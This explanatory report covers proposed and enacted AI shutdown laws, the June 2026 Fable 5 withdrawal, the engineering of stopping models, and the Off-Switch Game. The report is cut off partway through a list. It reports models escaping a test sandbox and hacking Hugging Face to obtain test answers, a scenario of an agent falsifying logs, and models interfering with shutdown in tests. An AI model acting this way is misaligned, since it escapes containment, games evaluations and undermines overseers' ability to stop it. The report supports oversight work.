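# Legal shutdown requirements for AI systems and the technical standards behind them

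## What a shutdown requirement is and how technical standards acquire legal force

A shutdown requirement is a legal duty on the company behind an AI system to be able to stop it from running. Politicians and reporters usually call it a "kill switch" rule. Lawmakers in California, Washington and London have all proposed one since 2024, and the European Union has adopted a narrower rule for certain high-risk systems, though the technical standard meant to support it is late. Congressman Ted Lieu's office stated in July 2026 that no existing rule required American developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervening (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The proposals that followed had not become law by early December.

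A statute can state a shutdown duty in one sentence, but an engineer who has to comply with it also needs to know which computers must stop, how quickly, and what would count as proof that they had stopped. In most industries, a technical standard supplies that detail. No agreed standard does so yet for the largest AI models.

### What there is to stop

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than hand-written rules. Training automatically adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run a copy of the model. Running a trained model is called inference. When a user types a question, for example, chips in a data centre use the weights to compute an answer.

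An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, by software that carries out the steps the model chooses and returns the results to it. An agent may work for hours without a person approving each step. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators tend to use a threshold instead, such as the cost of the computing power used in training.

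"Shut it down" could mean halting inference, cutting an agent off from its tools, or deleting the weights. The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), treats stopping inference and shutting down as separate abilities but does not define shutting down. It evidently does not mean deletion, since a company under a shutdown order would have to preserve the weights.

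### Capability, trigger and authority

Public debate about kill switches tends to conflate three things that a law has to settle separately. The shutdown capability is the standing ability to stop the system, which requires working controls and people who have access and know the procedure, even when nothing is wrong. The trigger is the event that justifies using it, for example a model interfering with an instruction to stop. The authority is the power to give the order. A company already has that power over its own systems, but legislators disagree about whether a government should have it too.

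The proposals combine these parts differently. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a switch but leave its use to the companies, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would also give the federal government power to order a shutdown. The company would keep the controls but have to obey the order, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. A British proposal is mainly about authority. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reports that in May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to give the government power to turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency.

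A government can also order a shutdown under a law written for another purpose. Lieu's office says that the Department of Commerce "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Such an order works only if the company can carry it out, which is the argument for requiring the capability in advance.

TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security firm Guardrail Technologies, supports a shutdown law in principle but complained to Computer Weekly that nobody had defined who decides, how fast, or what happens after a false alarm. He overstates the first point, at least for the federal bill, which gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. His point about speed is stronger, because the bill sets no specific time limit. He also called detection "the real bottleneck", since a company cannot stop activity it has not noticed.

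Of these parts, the capability is the easiest for engineers to standardise, because they can operate the control, time the shutdown and check for anything still running. Who may give the order is a political choice. Setting the triggers is partly political and partly technical. A legislature can write "loss of control" into a statute, but someone still has to work out which signs of it to look for in a company's logs.

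### Statutes, agency rules and technical standards

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Legislators often leave the detail to an agency, which issues rules. These rules bind companies because the statute authorises them, and the agency can amend them without going back to the legislature. A technical standard is a document on how to build or test something. Committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write standards, and many of their members come from the industry concerned. Companies may follow a standard because their customers or insurers expect them to, but they don't have to unless a law requires it. Government agencies also publish voluntary standards.

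The AI Kill Switch Act would use all of these instruments. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue a binding rule on shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment and publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down within 180 days. Companies could therefore spend three months under a binding duty before they saw the government's guidance on how to meet it. The department would also have to revisit the rule every year, which would give it a regular chance to add what engineers had learned.

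A voluntary standard can gain legal force in several ways, some more binding than others. The most binding is incorporation by reference, in which an agency issues a rule that requires companies to follow a named standard, so violating the standard is a violation of the law. US federal agencies must specify a particular edition, which stays binding until the agency amends its rule, even if the standards body publishes a newer one.

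European product law gives standards legal force without making them mandatory. The European Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies and cites the finished document in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the company as complying with the legal requirements that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

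A safe harbour protects those who follow a standard from a penalty or a lawsuit. Under a 2018 Ohio statute, a business that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A business that ignores these frameworks does not break the statute, but it cannot use the defence if it is sued.

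Courts can also give legal weight to a standard without legislation. In a negligence case the issue is whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side can offer an industry standard as evidence of what careful companies do. Judges do not have to treat that evidence as conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners at the time did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires.

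Each of these routes requires a finished standard. Until one exists, the statute or rule must define the duty on its own, so its wording matters a great deal.

### Requiring a result or requiring a device

Drafters can write a functional requirement, which sets the result and leaves the method to the manufacturer, or a design requirement, which prescribes the device. For car brakes, a functional requirement could be that a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour must stop within 70 metres. A design requirement could be that every wheel must have a hydraulic disc brake.

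An inspector can check the design requirement by looking under the car. But a car could have the prescribed brakes and still stop too slowly, and a manufacturer with a better idea could not use it until somebody changed the rule. Requiring the car to stop within seventy metres avoids both problems, but it needs a test procedure that specifies the road surface, the load in the car and how hard the driver presses the pedal, because stopping distance depends on all three. Engineers usually settle these details in a standard or in a technical annex to the rule.

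The American shutdown bills are functional in this sense. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The AI Kill Switch Act would require the ability to stop inference and end users' access. Neither bill prescribes a mechanism, such as a physical power cut-off at each data centre.

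They have no equivalent of the 70 metres. "Promptly" could mean within seconds or within a working day, and a company and a regulator could disagree about it in good faith. A functional requirement without a measure or a test is still a legal duty, and a company with no means of stopping its model would plainly be in breach. It is harder to judge whether a company with some means of stopping its model complies, and nearly all companies are likely to be in that position.

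### From the 2024 veto to the 2026 proposals

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Besides the shutdown capability, the bill would have required outside safety audits and clarified developers' legal liability. Several of the largest AI companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, although he wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill could curtail innovation at large companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In 2025 he signed a compromise, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents but does not mandate a kill switch.

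The subject came up again on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards deliberately turned off, and the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They also used a small number of accounts on other services without permission.

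OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its side before the two companies made contact. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and adopted stricter controls, accepting that they would slow its research. It also brought in outside reviewers, including METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that the attack involved hundreds of AI agents.

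The incident makes a stronger case for monitoring than for a kill switch, even though it has become the standard argument for a switch. OpenAI's account does not describe any failed attempt to stop the models. Containment failed, and nobody detected the problem in time to prevent the break-in. A shutdown capability limits the damage only once somebody knows that something is wrong. The incident does show that a model can cause harm outside the company before its release, when a law that covers only models on sale would not apply to it.

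Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure and cited the incident in support. Their draft is stamped 13 July, before the disclosure, which may be why it fits the case awkwardly. The federal power to order a shutdown would apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the bill does not settle whether it did.

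Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, followed with a bill in September. Just before he introduced it, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect it or two other AI bills then before Congress to move forward. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it with a single objection.

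California moved faster. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to require the kill switch he had vetoed two years earlier. In November they proposed baseline safety standards written by the state, verified company protocols for shutting models down, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's standards would refer to national and international ones, so the proposal assumes that such standards will exist.

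On 1 December Newsom said he would issue a further order the following week so that agencies could begin preparing for laws the legislature had not yet passed. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that lawmakers had already drafted bills and that a new legislature would take office on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law". In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary supporting the plan, Wiblin notes that a law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. He considers the delay dangerous. The delay would also give standards bodies some months to write the missing document, if they started at once.

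Paul and Kennedy had already argued on the Senate floor about the underlying question of whether a legal minimum should come before the standard. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the technology first, and warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and the software that doctors use to check prescriptions. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only delay action. Part of Paul's worry is about scope, which a legislature can narrow with a threshold. The rest is harder to resolve through drafting, because nobody yet knows how to specify or test the duty.

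## What shutting down an AI model involves

To comply with a shutdown duty, an engineer would first list everything that has to stop. The list is long for a hosted model, which runs on servers that its developer controls or rents and which users reach over a network. The developer runs many copies of the model at once, called instances, each occupying the memory of a group of chips. The instances may be spread across dozens of data centres that belong to several cloud companies. Agents may be using some of them to work through tasks on other people's computers, and a newer version of the model may still be in training.

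Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most AI companies already have ways to shut down their systems (The Indian Express, *AI kill switch*, 2026). Anthropic had used its own shutdown method three months earlier, under a government order. The timestamps from that evening are the best public evidence of how a large shutdown proceeds.

### The evening Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government phoned the company at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models stayed online. At 5:21 pm the company received a written order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order barred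 foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, but did not require a complete shutdown. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 8:50 pm, Anthropic's status page announced that the company had suspended access, according to a copy of the notice on IsDown, a site that tracks outages (*We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Eleven minutes later, Fable 5 was still answering at least one user, according to a log of requests that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) published. At about 9:26 pm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers Anthropic's models through its own cloud, posted that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Willison's log shows a refusal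 at 9:59 pm.

That one user therefore lost the model between 3 hours 40 minutes and 4 hours 38 minutes after the written order. Anthropic's engineers may have needed less time than that. Axios reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his colleagues were still talking to officials after they learned of the export rules, and nobody has published a timeline that separates those talks from the engineering work. The gap between 8:50 and 9:01 is more useful evidence, because it shows that a regulator who took the stopping time from the company's own notice would have got it wrong.

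### Deciding, and closing the front door

Staff first have to establish that a shutdown order is genuine and which model it covers. An extortionist could exploit a control that obeyed any convincing message, so staff need a way to authenticate orders, such as calling an official back on a number agreed in advance. A genuine order can also go unread if the only person who can approve it is asleep. Drills can measure both problems by timing the interval from receipt to an authenticated decision and counting how often staff accept a forged order or reject a real one.

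They also have to choose what to switch off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that controls exist at many levels, from the chips to the network, and that the model's developer does not always own them. At each level the controls can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The paper advises policymakers to look for the least disruptive measure that would halt the incident. That is sensible, but it requires knowing where the incident comes from, and nobody may know that in the first hour. It also requires the narrow control to exist. Anthropic had no control that could sort users by nationality, so an order about foreign nationals removed the model from Americans too.

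A company may also be unwilling to use a shutdown switch. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that even where a switch is trivial to build, companies have an incentive not to use it, because shutting down a system loses the company money and weakens its competitive position.

Once someone decides to shut down a model, the company refuses new requests to it. Users reach a hosted model through gateways, servers that check an account and pass the request on, and engineers can set the gateways to reject any request for that model. The change takes time to spread across regions, and engineers can overlook a route, such as a private connection for one large customer or an internal tool that only employees use. Testers should therefore measure the time of the last accepted request, which they can find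 by sending requests continuously from outside through every product and region. The log that Willison published is, in effect, a record of such a test on a single route.

Gateways sometimes block people by mistake. In October 2026 Anthropic wrongly paused some organisations as though they had reached their spending limits, and their requests failed until it fixed the fault, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026). OpenAI has also reported suspending some user accounts incorrectly. In both cases a control wrongly cut off users, though neither event shut down a model. A company could record each false activation of a shutdown control, how many users it affected and how long it took to reverse.

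### Ending what is already running

Closing the gateways does not stop requests that have already passed through them. A short answer finishes in seconds, but a long task can run for hours. Operators can let accepted requests finish, which engineers call draining, or kill the processes at once. The software that supervises a large service normally restarts any instance that crashes, so killed processes will come back unless an engineer first sets the intended number of instances to zero. A company can measure the share of instances still computing at each minute after the order, and the chips' electricity use provides a rough check that does not rely on the same software.

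There is little evidence of what the June shutdown involved. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that running sessions began to fail and that new requests fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8. The log that Willison published shows a plain refusal instead, so the behaviour may have differed between products. Anthropic described its action as "removing access", which could mean unloading the model from the chips or only closing the gateways. Closing the gateways is enough to stop people from misusing a model, but not to stop a model that is acting on its own inside the company's network.

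Agents add a further problem because they hold credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let them into other services. Some tokens stay valid until they expire, whatever happens to the account behind them, so some services may keep accepting a credential for a while after it is revoked. Testers can measure that delay, but they need a complete list of an agent's credentials to measure the share revoked. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) write in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that revocation might fail because an agent may hold credentials or accounts that no human knows about. OpenAI's models have already used other people's accounts, in the July intrusion.

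Stopping the model also does not stop the work it has already started. An agent usually stalls when its model is shut down, unless the customer has set the surrounding software to switch to another model. But programs the agent has launched and servers it has rented keep running, and tasks it has scheduled still start on time. A tester could check for this by having an agent start a known number of harmless jobs, ordering a shutdown, and counting the jobs still running. Few organisations seem to have tried anything like this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software and has an interest in an alarming figure, but the problem would remain unless the figure were greatly exaggerated.

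Training has to be stopped separately. Developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals during training, so an abrupt halt loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. A more likely problem is that the scheduling software treats the halt as a fault and resumes training from the checkpoint. The time of the last update to the weights shows when training stopped. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts, so the model is running and may be using tools. It could therefore still be acting inside a training run after the company has cut off every customer.

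### Waiting for four clouds

A developer that rents its computers cannot complete every step of a shutdown alone. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all offered Fable 5, so Anthropic had to get the model stopped on their systems as well as its own.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model runs on four clouds, each with a 99% chance of confirming a full stop within the time limit. If their failures are independent, all four confirm in time in 0.99^4, or about 96%, of cases. The company therefore misses its deadline about once in every 25 shutdowns, even though each cloud misses it only once in 100. To reach 99% overall, each cloud would need a success rate of about 99.75%.

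The four shutdowns may not be independent, since all four clouds might be acting on a command from the same script, with the same bug. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a complete stop would rise to 99%, but every failure would leave the model running on all four clouds. If they failed independently, a failure would usually leave it running on only one.

A shutdown takes as long as the slowest cloud. If three of the four clouds take two, three and four minutes and the last takes 40, the shutdown takes 40 minutes, and the average of about 12 would mislead a regulator. The share of instances stopped can also mislead. If the slow cloud hosts 50 of the model's 10,000 instances, the company can truthfully report that it stopped 99.5% of them within four minutes, while anyone with an account on that cloud can keep using the model for another 36. A sound test would measure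 both the share of instances stopped and the time until the last one stopped.

A cloud provider can confirm that it received a request, that it changed a setting, or that it checked and found nothing running. Only the last would show that the model had stopped on the provider's machines. In its June notice, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access.

### Keeping the evidence, and coming back

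Investigators will want the weights and the logs, and a hurried shutdown can destroy both. Cutting power erases the contents of the chips' memory, and routine software may delete old logs on schedule, which engineers can prevent by suspending automatic deletion as part of the procedure. The logs also have to be stored where the model cannot alter them, since an agent with enough access could falsify the record of its own actions. A company can test its logs by planting known events before a drill and measuring what share an investigator can recover afterwards. Anthropic already required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards, and that data would have helped in a real investigation.

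Other companies' products that use the model have to switch to a fallback. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on the evening of the order and told customers that the other Claude models still worked. The web-hosting company Netlify posted a notice at 4:25 am Eastern time the next morning that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). That was almost six and a half hours after the refusal in the log. Useful measures are how long a dependent service takes to switch over and how many requests fail before it does. The June withdrawal was an easy case, because the fallback came from the same company and was only a little weaker. An order covering all of a developer's models would leave all its customers looking for another supplier at the same time.

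The last step is to control restart. Someone has to authorise it, and until then nobody should be able to start an instance by accident. After the government's approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The export controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own products on 1 July, with cloud platforms to follow as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on AWS the same day.

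A service of this scale rarely restarts in a single step, even when no government is involved. In an ordinary outage on 5 June, five Claude models came back one at a time, the first after 17 minutes and the fifth after well over two hours, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for some models* (2026) records that on 7 July success rates returned to normal, errors reappeared, and the rates had to recover a second time. An operator should therefore keep monitoring for a while before declaring a stop or restart complete, counting any instances that start without authorisation during the shutdown and any faults that recur after the restart.

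### Copies the developer cannot reach

All of this assumes that the developer knows where the model is running and has some control over the machines, which is true for a hosted model. Vermeer told Hall that in the local case "you literally unplug a cable," and he thinks local measures would have been enough for the incidents so far. He also called a global shutdown almost impossible. The difficulty depends mainly on who has the weights.

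A customer may run its own copy of a model under licence. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on leased space in a data centre. The developer's contract governs what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so the developer can't perform most of the steps above. It can demand that the customer perform them, and the measures would then apply to the customer, who may have no night staff and may never have run a drill. In the scenario, the agent also feeds the firm false logs, so the people who could shut it down see no reason to do so.

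With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, there may be no contract and no customer list. The developer can take down the official download page, but people keep the copies they already have. According to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the British government has made a version of this point in rejecting calls for a kill switch, arguing that blocking a model would not stop someone from hosting it elsewhere. This does not rule out every shutdown duty, because the most capable models are mostly hosted, but it is a strong argument against expecting one duty to cover both hosted and open-weight models. Some buyers see the lack of a central switch as an advantage. After the June withdrawal, the Chinese company MiniMax promoted its own open-weight model by saying that nobody could switch it off centrally, The State of AI reported.

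A model is even harder to shut down if its weights have been stolen, because the holder has a reason to hide. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. They accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and issue an order. Vermeer has explored using other AI agents to find and disrupt a rogue system, which Hall describes as far more speculative than the other options.

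A model embedded in a device, such as a phone or a robot, runs on the device's own chip and may not need a network. The maker can send an update that disables the model, but the update arrives only when the device next connects. The natural measure of shutdown is the share of devices that have confirmed the update after an hour, a day and a month, and it may never reach 100%. The only way this case is easier than a data centre is that the owner can often switch off a single device by hand.

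Cutting electricity from outside works only if officials know which building to cut off. Colgan and colleagues place it last in a series of six escalating responses, after monitoring, disconnecting accounts, stopping the model, closing the facility and blocking its network links. Data centres also have backup generators and batteries, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid.

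Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a different kind of control to Hall: chips that stop unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute. Operators would not have to find a copy to stop it, because the chips would stop when the messages did. The design could in principle stop a model running on stolen weights if the thief used such chips, but it would not affect chips already sold without the feature. It would also cause accidental shutdowns. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so even if 99.999% of the messages arrived, each chip would miss about five a year and stop each time. Engineers could let a chip ignore a few missed messages, but deliberate shutdowns would then take longer.

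### When off is not safe

A shutdown leaves a system in a safe state if the stop itself does no harm. This is nearly true of a chatbot that helps with homework, but it may not be true of a model that a hospital or an electricity company has built into its work. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) cites the interconnection of power grids and financial systems as a reason against abrupt shutdowns. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could itself disrupt the economy if authorities used it too readily.

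One danger of shutting down a model is that it may leave a task half finished. An agent in a hospital might update a prescription by cancelling the old order and then entering the new one. If the model stops between the two actions, the patient has no prescription, and the record may not show that anything is missing. On a power grid, where generation has to match demand from second to second, an agent might be stopped after telling one plant to reduce its output but before telling another to increase it.

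The other danger is that users come to depend on the model. A hospital that has used one for a year to sort incoming test results may no longer have enough staff on shift to do it by hand. Outside AI, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and hospitals in several countries had to postpone appointments and operations. The Fable 5 withdrawal did not test this kind of dependence, since the model had been public for only three days.

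A safe state for AI therefore depends mostly on the system around the model. For the prescriptions, ordinary software could treat the two actions as a single transaction that either completes or reverses, then show a pharmacist what the agent left unfinished. For the grid, the system could hold the last settings that a human controller approved and return control to that person, or to the conventional software that did the job before. The model's developer cannot design these arrangements because it does not know all the ways customers use the model. The hospital knows how it uses the model, and can test the arrangements by cutting off the model on a quiet day and counting the tasks that went wrong.

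A graduated response, which slows or restricts a model before stopping it, would give a hospital that relies on it time to prepare, but would also give an agent in the middle of an attack more time to act. The operator can reduce this conflict by immediately removing the agent's ability to begin anything new and leaving ordinary software to finish or reverse what is already under way. Standards for factory machinery already allow for something similar by distinguishing a stop that cuts the power at once from one that keeps it on until the machine has come to rest.

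Hospitals need such arrangements whether or not any legislature passes a shutdown law. Besides the faults of 5 June and 7 July, The Next Web (2026) reported an outage on 23 June across several Claude models and products, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) reported that users could not select Fable 5 for 71 minutes on 17 July. A service that would hurt someone if its model became unavailable without warning was already unsafe in June. An order that lasts nearly three weeks is much harder to handle than an outage of a few hours, because a hospital that can bring in extra staff for an afternoon may not be able to do so for that long.

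Cutting a data centre's power can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia, data centres there switched to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, according to an incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. Voltage rose, and operators had to intervene to lower it. If an official ordered several large sites off the grid at once, it could cause a similar disturbance, and backup power might keep the model running anyway.

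### Whether the model cooperates

The steps so far require nothing from the model, because engineers close gateways, kill processes and cut cables from outside. In a separate line of work, researchers study whether a system can have a reason to accept being switched off. This matters because a capable agent could work against these controls, for instance by deceiving the staff who would otherwise use them. In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

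*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models shutdown as a mathematical game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which could be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

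Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human. The payoff is U if the action goes ahead and zero if the robot ends up off. Acting at once is therefore worth the expected value of U, written E[U], and switching off is worth zero. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This can never be less than the better of the other two options:

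E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting for the human to decide has an expected value of 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. The robot does strictly better by letting the human keep control of the switch whenever it thinks both a good and a bad outcome are possible. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting.

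The result depends on the robot being uncertain about what the human wants and treating the human's decision as good evidence of it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also examined what happens when the human makes mistakes. In the example, if the human chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still better than acting. At 40% the two are equal, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the human. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, it gains from waiting only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. With these symmetrical payoffs, the robot should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

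That rule suits an adviser better than an emergency control, because an operator deciding at night with partial logs may well be wrong more than 5% of the time. A robot can also be confident and mistaken. Ryan Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that errors in how programmers specify the robot's possible goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command, even if the robot calculates correctly from those specifications.

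Today's language models also differ from the robot in the game. Developers do not build them around explicit probabilities for what their users want, so the theorem does not predict what a particular model will do when someone tries to stop it. Training a model to accept shutdown may still make an emergency easier to handle. But a company that has to prove it can shut a model down would need to show that the controls outside the model work even if the model does not cooperate.

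## What laws and bills would require

A company that has to prove its controls work needs the law to specify five things: whether the law applies to it, what it must be able to stop, how quickly, who can order a stop, and which technical standard to follow. No American or British text so far settles all five. Most are bills, and Montana's is the only one in force, but legislators removed its shutdown requirement before passing it.

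### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, had the most exact definition of shutdown. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model or derivative that the developer controlled. A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies adapted with a limited amount of further training (fine-tuning), and copies combined with other software.

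Including training in SB 1047's shutdown requirement was a good decision, since a model can still be acting inside a training run after the company has cut off every customer. The duty also began before the first training run, so it applied whether or not the company ever released the model. If the unreleased OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face intrusion was above the bill's thresholds, OpenAI would have been required to have a way to stop it.

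After a dispute over open-weight models, Wiener amended the bill to limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. Developers had complained that earlier versions could make them responsible for copies on other people's computers, which they had no way to stop. Because developers could not have met such a duty, it would in practice have banned publishing weights.

That amendment left some copies that nobody had a duty to shut down. Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight covered model and spends $2 million on fine-tuning it. The original developer has no duty to shut down the copy because the bank controls it, and the bank has not spent enough to count as a developer. If the bank instead spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, it would become the developer of a new covered model, with its own shutdown duty.

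SB 1047 did not define control, so it is unclear who controls a model running on rented computers. In June 2026 Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud. A lawyer could argue that Anthropic controlled that copy because Amazon acted on its request, or that Amazon controlled it. The bill would have partly addressed this by separately requiring companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run such a model.

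The bill would have required each developer to set its own conditions for a full shutdown, describe them in its safety protocol, and take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown, though the state's Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke the law. The bill did not specify a standard for shutdown, but it would have required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

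Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that the experts Newsom then commissioned agreed that size alone was a poor test.

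The governor did not single out the shutdown duty for criticism, so his change of mind in 2026 is less of a reversal than it looks. However, if he had wanted to keep the duty, he could have asked for a narrower bill in 2025, and the compromise he signed that year left it out.

### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, now before the US House of Representatives, also sets its threshold at $100 million of computing power. It relies on cost alone, without counting operations, and measures that cost at "the prevailing market price of cloud computing in the United States". SB 1047 used the price at the start of training. If "prevailing" means the current price, a model whose training would have cost $120 million when it was built would no longer be covered once cloud prices fell by a quarter, because the same computing would then cost $90 million, even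 though the model would be just as capable.

A company has to meet three further conditions: it operates such a model or a system that incorporates one; it offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar; and it and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

If "such technology" in the revenue condition means each model separately, a new model is outside the law until the year after it starts earning money. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If the phrase means all of a company's covered models together, revenue from the older models brings the new one under the law. The second reading is more sensible, but the drafters could have avoided the ambiguity by counting the company's total revenue, as California's SB 53 does.

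The condition about operating a system that incorporates a model could also cover companies that did not build the model. A software firm that earned $600 million from a coding assistant based on another company's model might well qualify. The firm could stop its product from sending requests, but it could not stop inference on the developer's chips. The bill has no clear equivalent of SB 1047's limit to what a developer controls, beyond the phrase "of such covered entity".

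The bill probably does not cover companies that only publish weights for download, unless a download page counts as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. It exempts companies that offer their models solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revise both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after, considering a model's capabilities and how its weights are made available. The Secretary could therefore address part of Newsom's objection to size-based thresholds without new legislation.

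The company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
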